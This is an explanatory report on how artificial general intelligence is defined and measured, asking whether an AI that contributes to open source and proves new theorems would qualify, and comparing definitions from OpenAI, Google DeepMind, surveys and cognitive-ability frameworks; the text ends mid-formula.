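# Would an AI that contributes to open source and proves new theorems count as AGI? Definitions of general intelligence and the tests for it

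## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's and at least as good, but the field has not agreed on a more precise definition. When OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people disagreed about whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" in a post reproduced in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, offered to eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

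This disagreement is partly about facts, since anyone can look for the failures Walsh predicted, and partly about the meaning of "AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes an earlier dispute, from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in a model of the time. Both sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

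One way to judge whether an AI is AGI is to name an achievement so hard that presumably only a general intelligence could manage it. Contributing useful code to open-source software and proving new theorems are two candidates. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people already take correct solutions to open mathematical problems as evidence of AGI. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that an internal model had solved ten such problems, one of them open since 1999, and published proofs that a computer can check step by step.

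### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in a paper about weapons. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) to warn that self-copying factories, and AI able to run them, could set off an arms race. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and stand in for people in nearly any industrial or military operation. Consciousness was beside the point for him. He cared whether a machine could replace a human brain in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle. Hardly anyone noticed the paper, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

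About five years later another group came up with the same term without knowing that Gubrud had used it. Ben Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". But Peter Voss, another researcher in the circle, told Intel in an interview that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the name together. Goertzel did not love the name, but he preferred it to "strong AI", which philosophers already used for a thesis of John Searle's about machines and minds. "Strong AI" also implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair to IBM's chess computer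 Deep Blue.

Some AI researchers adopted the word "general" partly in protest. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes researchers who felt their colleagues had drifted into building systems for single tasks and wanted to return to the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as an insult to everybody else's research.

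Companies then adopted the term. DeepMind's founders put it on the front page of their first business plan in 2010, Kahn reports, and OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the terms gave it commercial rights to the technology only until AGI arrived, so someone had to decide when that had happened. Willison (2026) traces the attempts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the 2023 agreement, according to documents described by the news site The Information, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate roughly $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would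 run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. When reporters asked Brockman that September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this remark as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term.

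Gubrud needed a word for a danger, Goertzel needed one for a research programme, and the two companies needed to define an event that they could date. A definition that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

### Generality and level

The term also conflates two quantities that can vary separately. Generality is the range of tasks or situations a system can handle, and level is how well it handles any one of them. Musser illustrates the difference with two examples in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt a poem, a translation or a sum. Years earlier, Goertzel had distinguished "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence". He added that no real system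 will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

Generality comes in degrees. Judging a system's level of ability also requires comparing it with a particular person or group. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised this difficulty with Information Age when discussing another of OpenAI's phrases for AGI, "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools. A system might beat a typical adult at every task on a list but lose to a specialist at each one.

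Much of the disagreement about whether AGI has arrived comes from people weighing generality and level of ability differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with language models. He requires generality but not a high level of ability. He also said that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or ability well beyond that of humans. By that definition, a very general system of middling ability is far from AGI.

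A hard new theorem is proof of a high level at one thing. How much it reveals about generality is far less obvious.

### Software, proofs and tests

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to, such as the Linux operating system, which runs much of the internet. Suppose a calendar program mishandles leap years. A contributor copies the code, fixes the fault, usually adds a small test that would have caught it, and submits the change as a pull request. Automated tests run on the change. Then a maintainer, who shares responsibility for what enters the project and for keeping it working, reads the change and may accept ("merge") it, ask for revisions or reject it. A merged pull request can be anything from a corrected spelling mistake in the manual to a redesign that took a year of work and argument.

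A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved by deriving it logically from axioms or earlier theorems. Until it is proved, it is a conjecture, however many examples support it. Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which is slow and sometimes fails. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended and whether it is worth knowing. New facts are easy to produce, since a computer that multiplies two random forty-digit numbers has almost certainly established one that nobody had written down before. People who offer new theorems as a sign of intelligence mean results that mathematicians wanted and did not have.

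A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps notes for it between steps and feeds back the results of its actions. The choice of harness can greatly change the score, so any judgment about AGI applies to the model and harness together. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, in the harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The same model scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the second harness improved the model's memory.

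### The two-ability system

Real systems are awkward cases for a question about definitions, because people often know what else the systems can do. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes OpenAI showing Astra formatting a legal contract and booking a tennis court. Someone who knows this will find it hard to ignore when asked whether Astra's mathematics makes it AGI.

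Suppose an AI system makes open-source contributions that maintainers accept and proves new theorems, and we know nothing else about it. This report calls it the two-ability system. It may or may not be able to hold a conversation, remember last week or learn a card game from someone's explanation.

Very different systems fit the description of an AI that contributes to open source and proves new theorems. One is a pair of specialised programs, one for code and one for formal proofs, behind a single interface that sends each request to the right program. Another can also do whatever a capable office worker does at a computer. The two might have identical records of merged pull requests and checked proofs.

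### Necessary, sufficient, or evidence

The question of whether an AI that contributes to open source and proves new theorems would count as AGI combines three questions: whether AGI requires these two abilities, whether having them guarantees that a system is AGI, and whether having them makes that more likely. One can answer no to the first two and yes to the third.

Contributing to open source and proving new theorems are necessary for AGI if no system can be AGI without them. Most people can do neither. Most adults have never written a program, let alone had a change merged into one, and the very few who prove new theorems usually have years of specialist training. If AGI means matching a typical adult, a system could qualify without either ability. Legg informally defines AGI this way; Kahn quotes him asking for an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically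 do". If AGI instead means matching the best specialist in every field, both abilities are necessary, since programming and mathematics are among the fields.

A typical adult who cannot fix a software bug today could probably learn to fix a simple one within months. A definition that counts the capacity to learn might therefore require an AGI to be able to learn this skill, even if it lacks it at first. It is more doubtful that most adults could learn to prove theorems that mathematicians want.

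The two abilities are sufficient for AGI if anything that has them must be AGI. A single counterexample would show that they are not, and the pair of specialised programs seems to be one, if such a pair could exist. A defender of sufficiency may reply that it could not, because maintainers ask for reasons, change their minds and refer to things outside the code, and any program that kept satisfying them would need many other abilities too. This may be right, but Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, a game long associated with human intellect, without having such wider abilities.

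Evidence is a weaker relation than either. Fluent Finnish is not necessary for having grown up in Finland, where some families speak Swedish, and it is not sufficient, because foreigners can learn it. Still, on hearing a stranger speak fluent Finnish one should think a Finnish childhood much more likely than before. Probability theory makes the idea exact. Let G stand for "the system is generally intelligent" and E for "the system has the two abilities". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, then gives:

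P(G | E) / P(not G | E) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | not G)]

The left side is the odds that the system is generally intelligent, given E. The first bracket on the right is the odds before E is known, and the second is the strength of the evidence. If E were necessary for G, P(E | G) would be 1, and if E were sufficient for G, P(E | not G) would be 0. For E to count as evidence for G, P(E | G) only has to be larger than P(E | not G).

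The result depends heavily on the second bracket. Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge begins with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and believes that half of all generally intelligent systems would have the two abilities. If only one narrow system in a hundred would have them, the evidence multiplies the odds by 50, and the probability rises to about 85%. If one narrow system in four would have them, the odds only double, and the probability rises to about 18%. Two judges can therefore accept every pull request and every proof as genuine and still reach very different probabilities, because they disagree about what a system without generality could do. The objection that Quattrociocchi and colleagues raise can be read this way, since they hold that statistical approximation, which in their view falls short of general intelligence, is enough to produce impressive results. Nobody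 can estimate either side of the fraction, even roughly, without first saying what G means.

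## AGI as matching people at tasks and paid work

Many definitions of AGI compare a system's output with people's, regardless of how the system produces it. Under these definitions, a system is AGI if it does a large enough share of some set of tasks at least as well as some group of people. Anyone applying such a definition has to know which tasks are included, what share is enough, who the people are (the comparator), whether some tasks count more than others, and how much the system may cost to run. Every definition in wide use leaves at least one of these unspecified.

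### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable ...". "Most" presumably means more than half, but counting occupations, tasks, hours or wages could give four different answers. The charter also doesn't specify which humans, and outperforming the average bookkeeper is much easier than outperforming the best one. It sets no limit on cost, so a system that did a bookkeeper's job well but was too expensive for anyone to buy, at a thousand times the salary, would still count.

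Physical work such as nursing and plumbing also has economic value, so a literal reading of the charter calls for robots. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, doubt that OpenAI meant this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. Their paper, *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviews nine definitions and offers a new one. They like that the charter's definition doesn't depend on how a system works and that it uses an existing measure, but they point out that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no definite price. They also think defining AGI by economic value seems to require deployment, but a system might be able to do a job that the law reserves for people and so never earn anything from it.

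Prices also move. If a machine translates documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of economic value than before, and whatever people still do better makes up a larger one. With weights taken from current wages, a system could keep improving for years without reaching "most". Fixing the weights at a chosen year would solve this, but the charter names no year. (The profit threshold in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft is a different rule again, since a company can earn a great deal from narrow products.)

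The system's two abilities count unequally under the charter. Software development is a large, well-paid occupation, but hardly anyone earns a living by proving theorems, so even complete mastery of theorem proving would add almost nothing to the total paid work the system could do. Volunteers also write much open-source software without pay, and weighting work by wages would miss their contributions even where businesses depend on them.

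According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission*, OpenAI's charter concentrated on developing AGI safely, while its new principles present AI mainly as a tool that is already changing society.

### Definitions written for surveys

Forecasters need a definition precise enough that many people can answer the same question. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports a survey that 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. It defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and they judge what machines could do rather than what employers have adopted. Because the definition covers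 every task, nobody has to decide how much each one counts, and the cost limit is explicit. But the definition doesn't specify which human workers machines must outperform, and a single task that is hard to automate, perhaps a physical one, can delay the milestone for decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

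That specifies the share, the point of comparison and the cost, but not the list of tasks in each occupation or how to count them. A footnote to the same article gives a different definition, in which the system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could beat nine tenths of tax advisers without beating the best one, so the two definitions could be met at different times.

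### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid that has performance on one axis and generality on the other. The examples below are theirs, from 2023. A 2025 revision renamed the fourth level, previously called "Virtuoso".

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
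|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software | People doing piecework through a computer, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | Emerging AGI: ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI: none |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI: none |
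| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI: none |
| 5. Superhuman: better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: none |

At the first level, Emerging, a system only has to match an unskilled person. From Competent upward, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, these are people who are literate and fluent in English. For theorem proving, they are people who can prove theorems, so even the Competent level is demanding. The median of the whole population would be a poor standard for theorem proving, because the typical adult has proved no new theorems and any system that proved one would exceed it.

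Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at a few. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but still weak at mathematics and at getting facts right. They thought the Competent level best matched many earlier definitions of AGI, including Legg's, and placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd draws on the same framework and judges a more recent system "impressively general, but not yet AGI."

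Morris and colleagues define the levels in terms of "most" tasks, but for testing they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably short of 100%. A system that passes 60% of the tasks would meet the first standard but not the second. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some are compulsory. They propose no benchmark, but would like a "living" one, to which testers keep adding tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, still finds that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that nobody has fixed a procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the company that wrote the levels.

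*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five degrees of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid has only two, narrow and general. This matters for an AI that contributes to open source and proves new theorems. From what we know of it, it belongs somewhere high in the narrow column, which allows for a "set of tasks". If it turned out to draft contracts and teach chemistry too, someone would have to decide when a set of tasks becomes a wide range, because the grid sets no threshold.

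The grid differs from the charter in two other ways. Under the grid, a general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, so already being able to do many things is not enough. Morris and colleagues also put autonomy, which is part of OpenAI's definition, on a separate scale that runs from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. In their view, designers choose how much autonomy to give a system, and a very capable AGI might only ever be used as a tool.

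### Minimal AGI and powerful AI

Shane Legg, a co-author of the grid, also uses a simpler scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He informally defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the mental work people ordinarily do. Full AGI would match everything human minds can do, including rare achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Important new theorems would seem to belong with full AGI.

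Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. The system first has to pass a broad suite of typical human tasks. Then teams of people with access to every detail of the system spend months looking for a weak point. If they find none, the system counts as minimal AGI. The second stage is sensible because nobody can list every task a person can do. The result still depends on what the searchers count as a typical task and how they treat lapses, since people also sometimes fail at ordinary things.

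Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. Such a system could, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult codebases from scratch. It could also use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone for days or weeks on a task. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

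Amodei compares powerful AI to Nobel Prize winners, but there is no Nobel Prize for programming or mathematics, so the comparison is shorthand for the very best people. He also leaves open which fields are "relevant". His examples imply that powerful AI must be able to prove theorems and write difficult software, but that these abilities are not sufficient.

### One system, several verdicts

Set side by side, the definitions differ in nearly every part:

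| Definition | Tasks | Share | Comparator | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work; physical work unclear | "Most" | "Humans" | Economic value; measure open | Open |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | All | "Human workers" | Not needed | Below human labour |
| Competent AGI | Non-physical tasks, including learning; list open | "Most", or "a very high percentage" | Median adult with the skill | Open | Open |
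| Minimal AGI | Typical cognitive tasks; list open | All that testers can find | Most people | Not needed | Open |
| Powerful AI | "Relevant" fields | Most | Nobel Prize winner | Open | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90% | 90th-percentile professional | Open within an occupation | Up to five times human labour |

The share of tasks on which a system beats people depends on which people it is compared with. In an invented economy of ten tasks, a system might beat the median adult on nine, a 90th-percentile professional on six and the best specialist on three.

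| Task | Strongest comparator the system beats | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults | Best specialist | 8% |
| Proving theorems | Best specialist | 1% |
| Translating documents | Best specialist | 2% |
| Bookkeeping | 90th-percentile professional | 9% |
| Drafting contracts | 90th-percentile professional | 7% |
| Reading X-rays | 90th-percentile professional | 5% |
| Managing a team | Median adult | 26% |
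| Teaching a class | Median adult | 18% |
| Selling to businesses | Median adult | 14% |
| Handling emergency calls | None | 10% |

For a comparator c, the system's score is

S(c) = w₁b₁(c) + w₂b₂(c) + … + w₁₀b₁₀(c)

where wᵢ is the weight of task i, the weights add up to 1, and bᵢ(c) is 1 if the system beats c at that task and 0 if it does not. With equal weights, the scores are 90% against the median adult, 60% against the strong professional and 30% against the best specialist. With wages as weights, they are 90%, 32% and 11%.

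If OpenAI's "most" means more than half, the system is AGI when compared with the median adult, whether we count tasks or weight them by wages. It is not AGI by either measure when compared with the best specialist. Compared with the strong professional, it is AGI if we count tasks but not if we weight them by wages, because the well-paid work in this economy is managing, teaching and selling. Different wages could change these results. If fixing software faults earned half of all wages, and the remaining tasks shared the other half in the same proportions as before, the system would outperform even the best specialists at about 52% of work by value, which would be enough to meet the definition.

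The AI is not high-level machine intelligence, because it can't handle emergency calls. It falls short of the Forecasting Research Institute's 90% threshold, and it beats the best specialists in too few fields to be powerful AI. It is unclear whether it is Competent AGI, because it beats the median skilled adult on between six and nine of the tasks, which is "most" but may not be "a very high percentage". Whether it could be minimal AGI depends on whether handling emergency calls is something people typically do.

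### The argument that language models already qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then drop requirements that, in their view, people impose only on machines. Erika Johnson, who summarised the argument for the University of California, lists four: perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of thinking, and superhuman abilities. No individual meets the first, second or fourth.

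Chen and colleagues argue that we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as writing that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates".

Chen and colleagues sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest, the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. In Alan Turing's test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text messages, and in a 2025 study judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models had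 reached the first two tiers, and that the third cannot be a requirement for general intelligence, since very few people reach it.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that such a cascade can establish general intelligence only if each tier measures the capacity it is supposed to measure. In their view, the tiers do not together measure one fixed property. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which systems that had saturated its predecessor scored in the low single digits. Astra's scores on the next version have made the example dated, but the objection does not depend on it. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

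The two-ability system illustrates the objection. A person who can prove a theorem that mathematicians want can also read and hold a conversation, so in people a high tier implies the lower ones. This inference is unsafe for machines, because a program that searches for formal proofs might reach a high tier in mathematics without reaching the lowest one at all. Chen and colleagues partly answer the objection, since they claimed that language models had reached both of the lower tiers and did not infer one from the other. But then the argument depends more on the breadth of the evidence than on how high a system climbs in any single field.

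Subasioglu and Subasioglu think their stronger argument is that a test score reflects both ability and prior exposure to the material. An intelligent adult who has never studied Roman law could fail an exam in it, while a system trained on the answers could pass without being intelligent. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so they cannot tell how much of a score comes from ability. Proving new theorems is less open to this problem than most tests, because a system cannot have read a proof that nobody had written, although it may have read all the parts.

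A related objection applies to every definition that compares outputs. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin recalls that a large enough look-up table could in principle produce the right response to every typed input without being intelligent. Maudlin argues that we infer intelligence from people's behaviour partly because we know they produce that behaviour in roughly the way we do. Morris and colleagues would not be troubled by this, since they define AGI by what a system can do, whether or not it thinks. Their definition can serve someone predicting AI's effect on jobs, because the table would displace just as many workers as an intelligent machine with the same outputs, but anyone asking whether a machine is intelligent has reason to side with Maudlin.

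In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that general intelligence originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by lowering that standard. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to answer confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as a sign of different underlying processes. The difference also appears in the output, so a test could detect it by scoring confidence as well as correctness.

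### Freelance projects

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to the labour market. Citing studies from 2023, they write that even the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. More recent evidence comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architectural drawing, game development and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and any files the work requires. Human evaluators then compare its result with the one a human professional delivered, and the main score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good.

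In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. "A small fraction" is now out of date for this kind of work. But 41.3% is less than half, so Fable 5.2 would not meet OpenAI's "most" even if these projects were the whole economy.

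These freelance projects are a small part of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, which excludes much of what employees do. The test also doesn't require maintaining the result for a year or deciding which projects are worth doing. The selection leans towards design, video and other media, so the score could underestimate or overestimate performance on office work in general. The main score gives cheap and expensive projects equal weight, and gives no credit for a nearly finished result that a client could repair in an hour. It compares the AI's work with that of whichever freelancer did the job, rather than with a known percentile of human performance. A system that could only fix software and prove theorems would fail most of these projects.

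### How far the definition moves a forecast

In November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. When the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May about a broader milestone, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

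Those dates are conditional. The institute first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and both groups gave a median of 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming this happens. The experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A forecaster who gave all these median answers would put the unconditional chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

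The gap of two decades or more cannot all be put down to the definition, because Legg and the panel are different people, they answered half a year apart, and the panel was also predicting its own future agreement. Legg's own forecasts for the two definitions give a better comparison. In the interview that The Decoder reports, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, a much smaller gap. The distinction between minimal and full AGI also matters for reading Legg's other remarks. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports Legg saying in September that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. The new institute, of which Legg is a director, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That is close to full AGI, but Legg's November forecast implies that minimal AGI had not arrived either.

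The AI Impacts surveys contain a much larger gap, between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Besides high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. A year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164. Yet an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large task, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, attributes the later date partly to economic deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. The 69-year gap in the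 2023 survey may come from the wording, if "occupation" brought to mind whole jobs, with their responsibilities and awkward exceptions, while "task" suggested something smaller.

Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive, even when they use the same definition.

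## AGI as a full set of human mental abilities

Tasks change as work changes, and people haven't agreed on which ones belong in a definition of AGI. An alternative is to list the mental abilities people bring to any task, such as memory and reasoning, and check whether a machine has each of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, defining AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility means breadth, and proficiency means skill in each area. Physical skills and economic value don't count. Gary Marcus, a co-author, also helped write the reply to Chen and colleagues.

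### Ten domains and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities to test. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many mental tests and studying how the scores correlate. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another and also, less reliably, on puzzles with shapes. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying abilities that would produce this pattern. The theory has a general factor at the top, which reflects how all the scores tend to rise together. The next level has broad abilities, such as reasoning, and the lowest has more than 80 narrow ones, such as learning pairs of items.

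One standard list, by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, contains sixteen broad abilities. The AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which McGrew co-authored, leaves out six of them, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The omitted abilities are mostly senses and motor skills, such as smell and touch, but also include specialist knowledge. The definition arranges the rest into ten domains worth ten points each.

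| Domain | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
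| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

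Each domain has ten points, divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (working out a rule from examples) is worth four points. Deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth two each, and planning and adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback) are worth one each. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction (2), theory of mind (2) and planning (1), half marks for induction (2) and none for adaptation, so it scored 7 out of 10 in this domain.

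GPT-5 had what researchers call a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. It earned full marks for mathematics but could store no new long-term memories. It lost points for retrieval because it often made up facts, and for speed because it was slow with images and sound, though very fast with text. The score shows the gaps in such a profile better than the peaks because no domain can earn more than ten points. A system that proves research-level theorems therefore scores no higher in mathematics than one that has mastered calculus.

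In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd also used GPT-5's 57% score when judging whether AGI had arrived, but GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its score is a poor guide to Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

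A full score also requires more than the definition suggests. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss both the question on the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every tested area, not just someone with a degree.

An AI known only to contribute to open source and prove new theorems would earn few points for those skills. The tests have no domain for programming, and their mathematics stops at calculus. Proving new theorems would probably earn the system ten points for mathematics and two for deduction. Even that isn't certain, because one of the arithmetic questions is a story about someone buying bags of pens, and a program that reads only formal statements couldn't attempt it. To satisfy maintainers, the system might also need to read and write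 well, which would add at most ten more points. A system could also score 100% without ever having written a program or proved anything new. The two abilities are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI under this definition.

### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores because it lets strength in some domains make up for complete failure in another.

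The generalised mean, a formula that Fourati borrows from mathematics, has an adjustable number, p, that controls how far strong scores can compensate for weak ones. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, it is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

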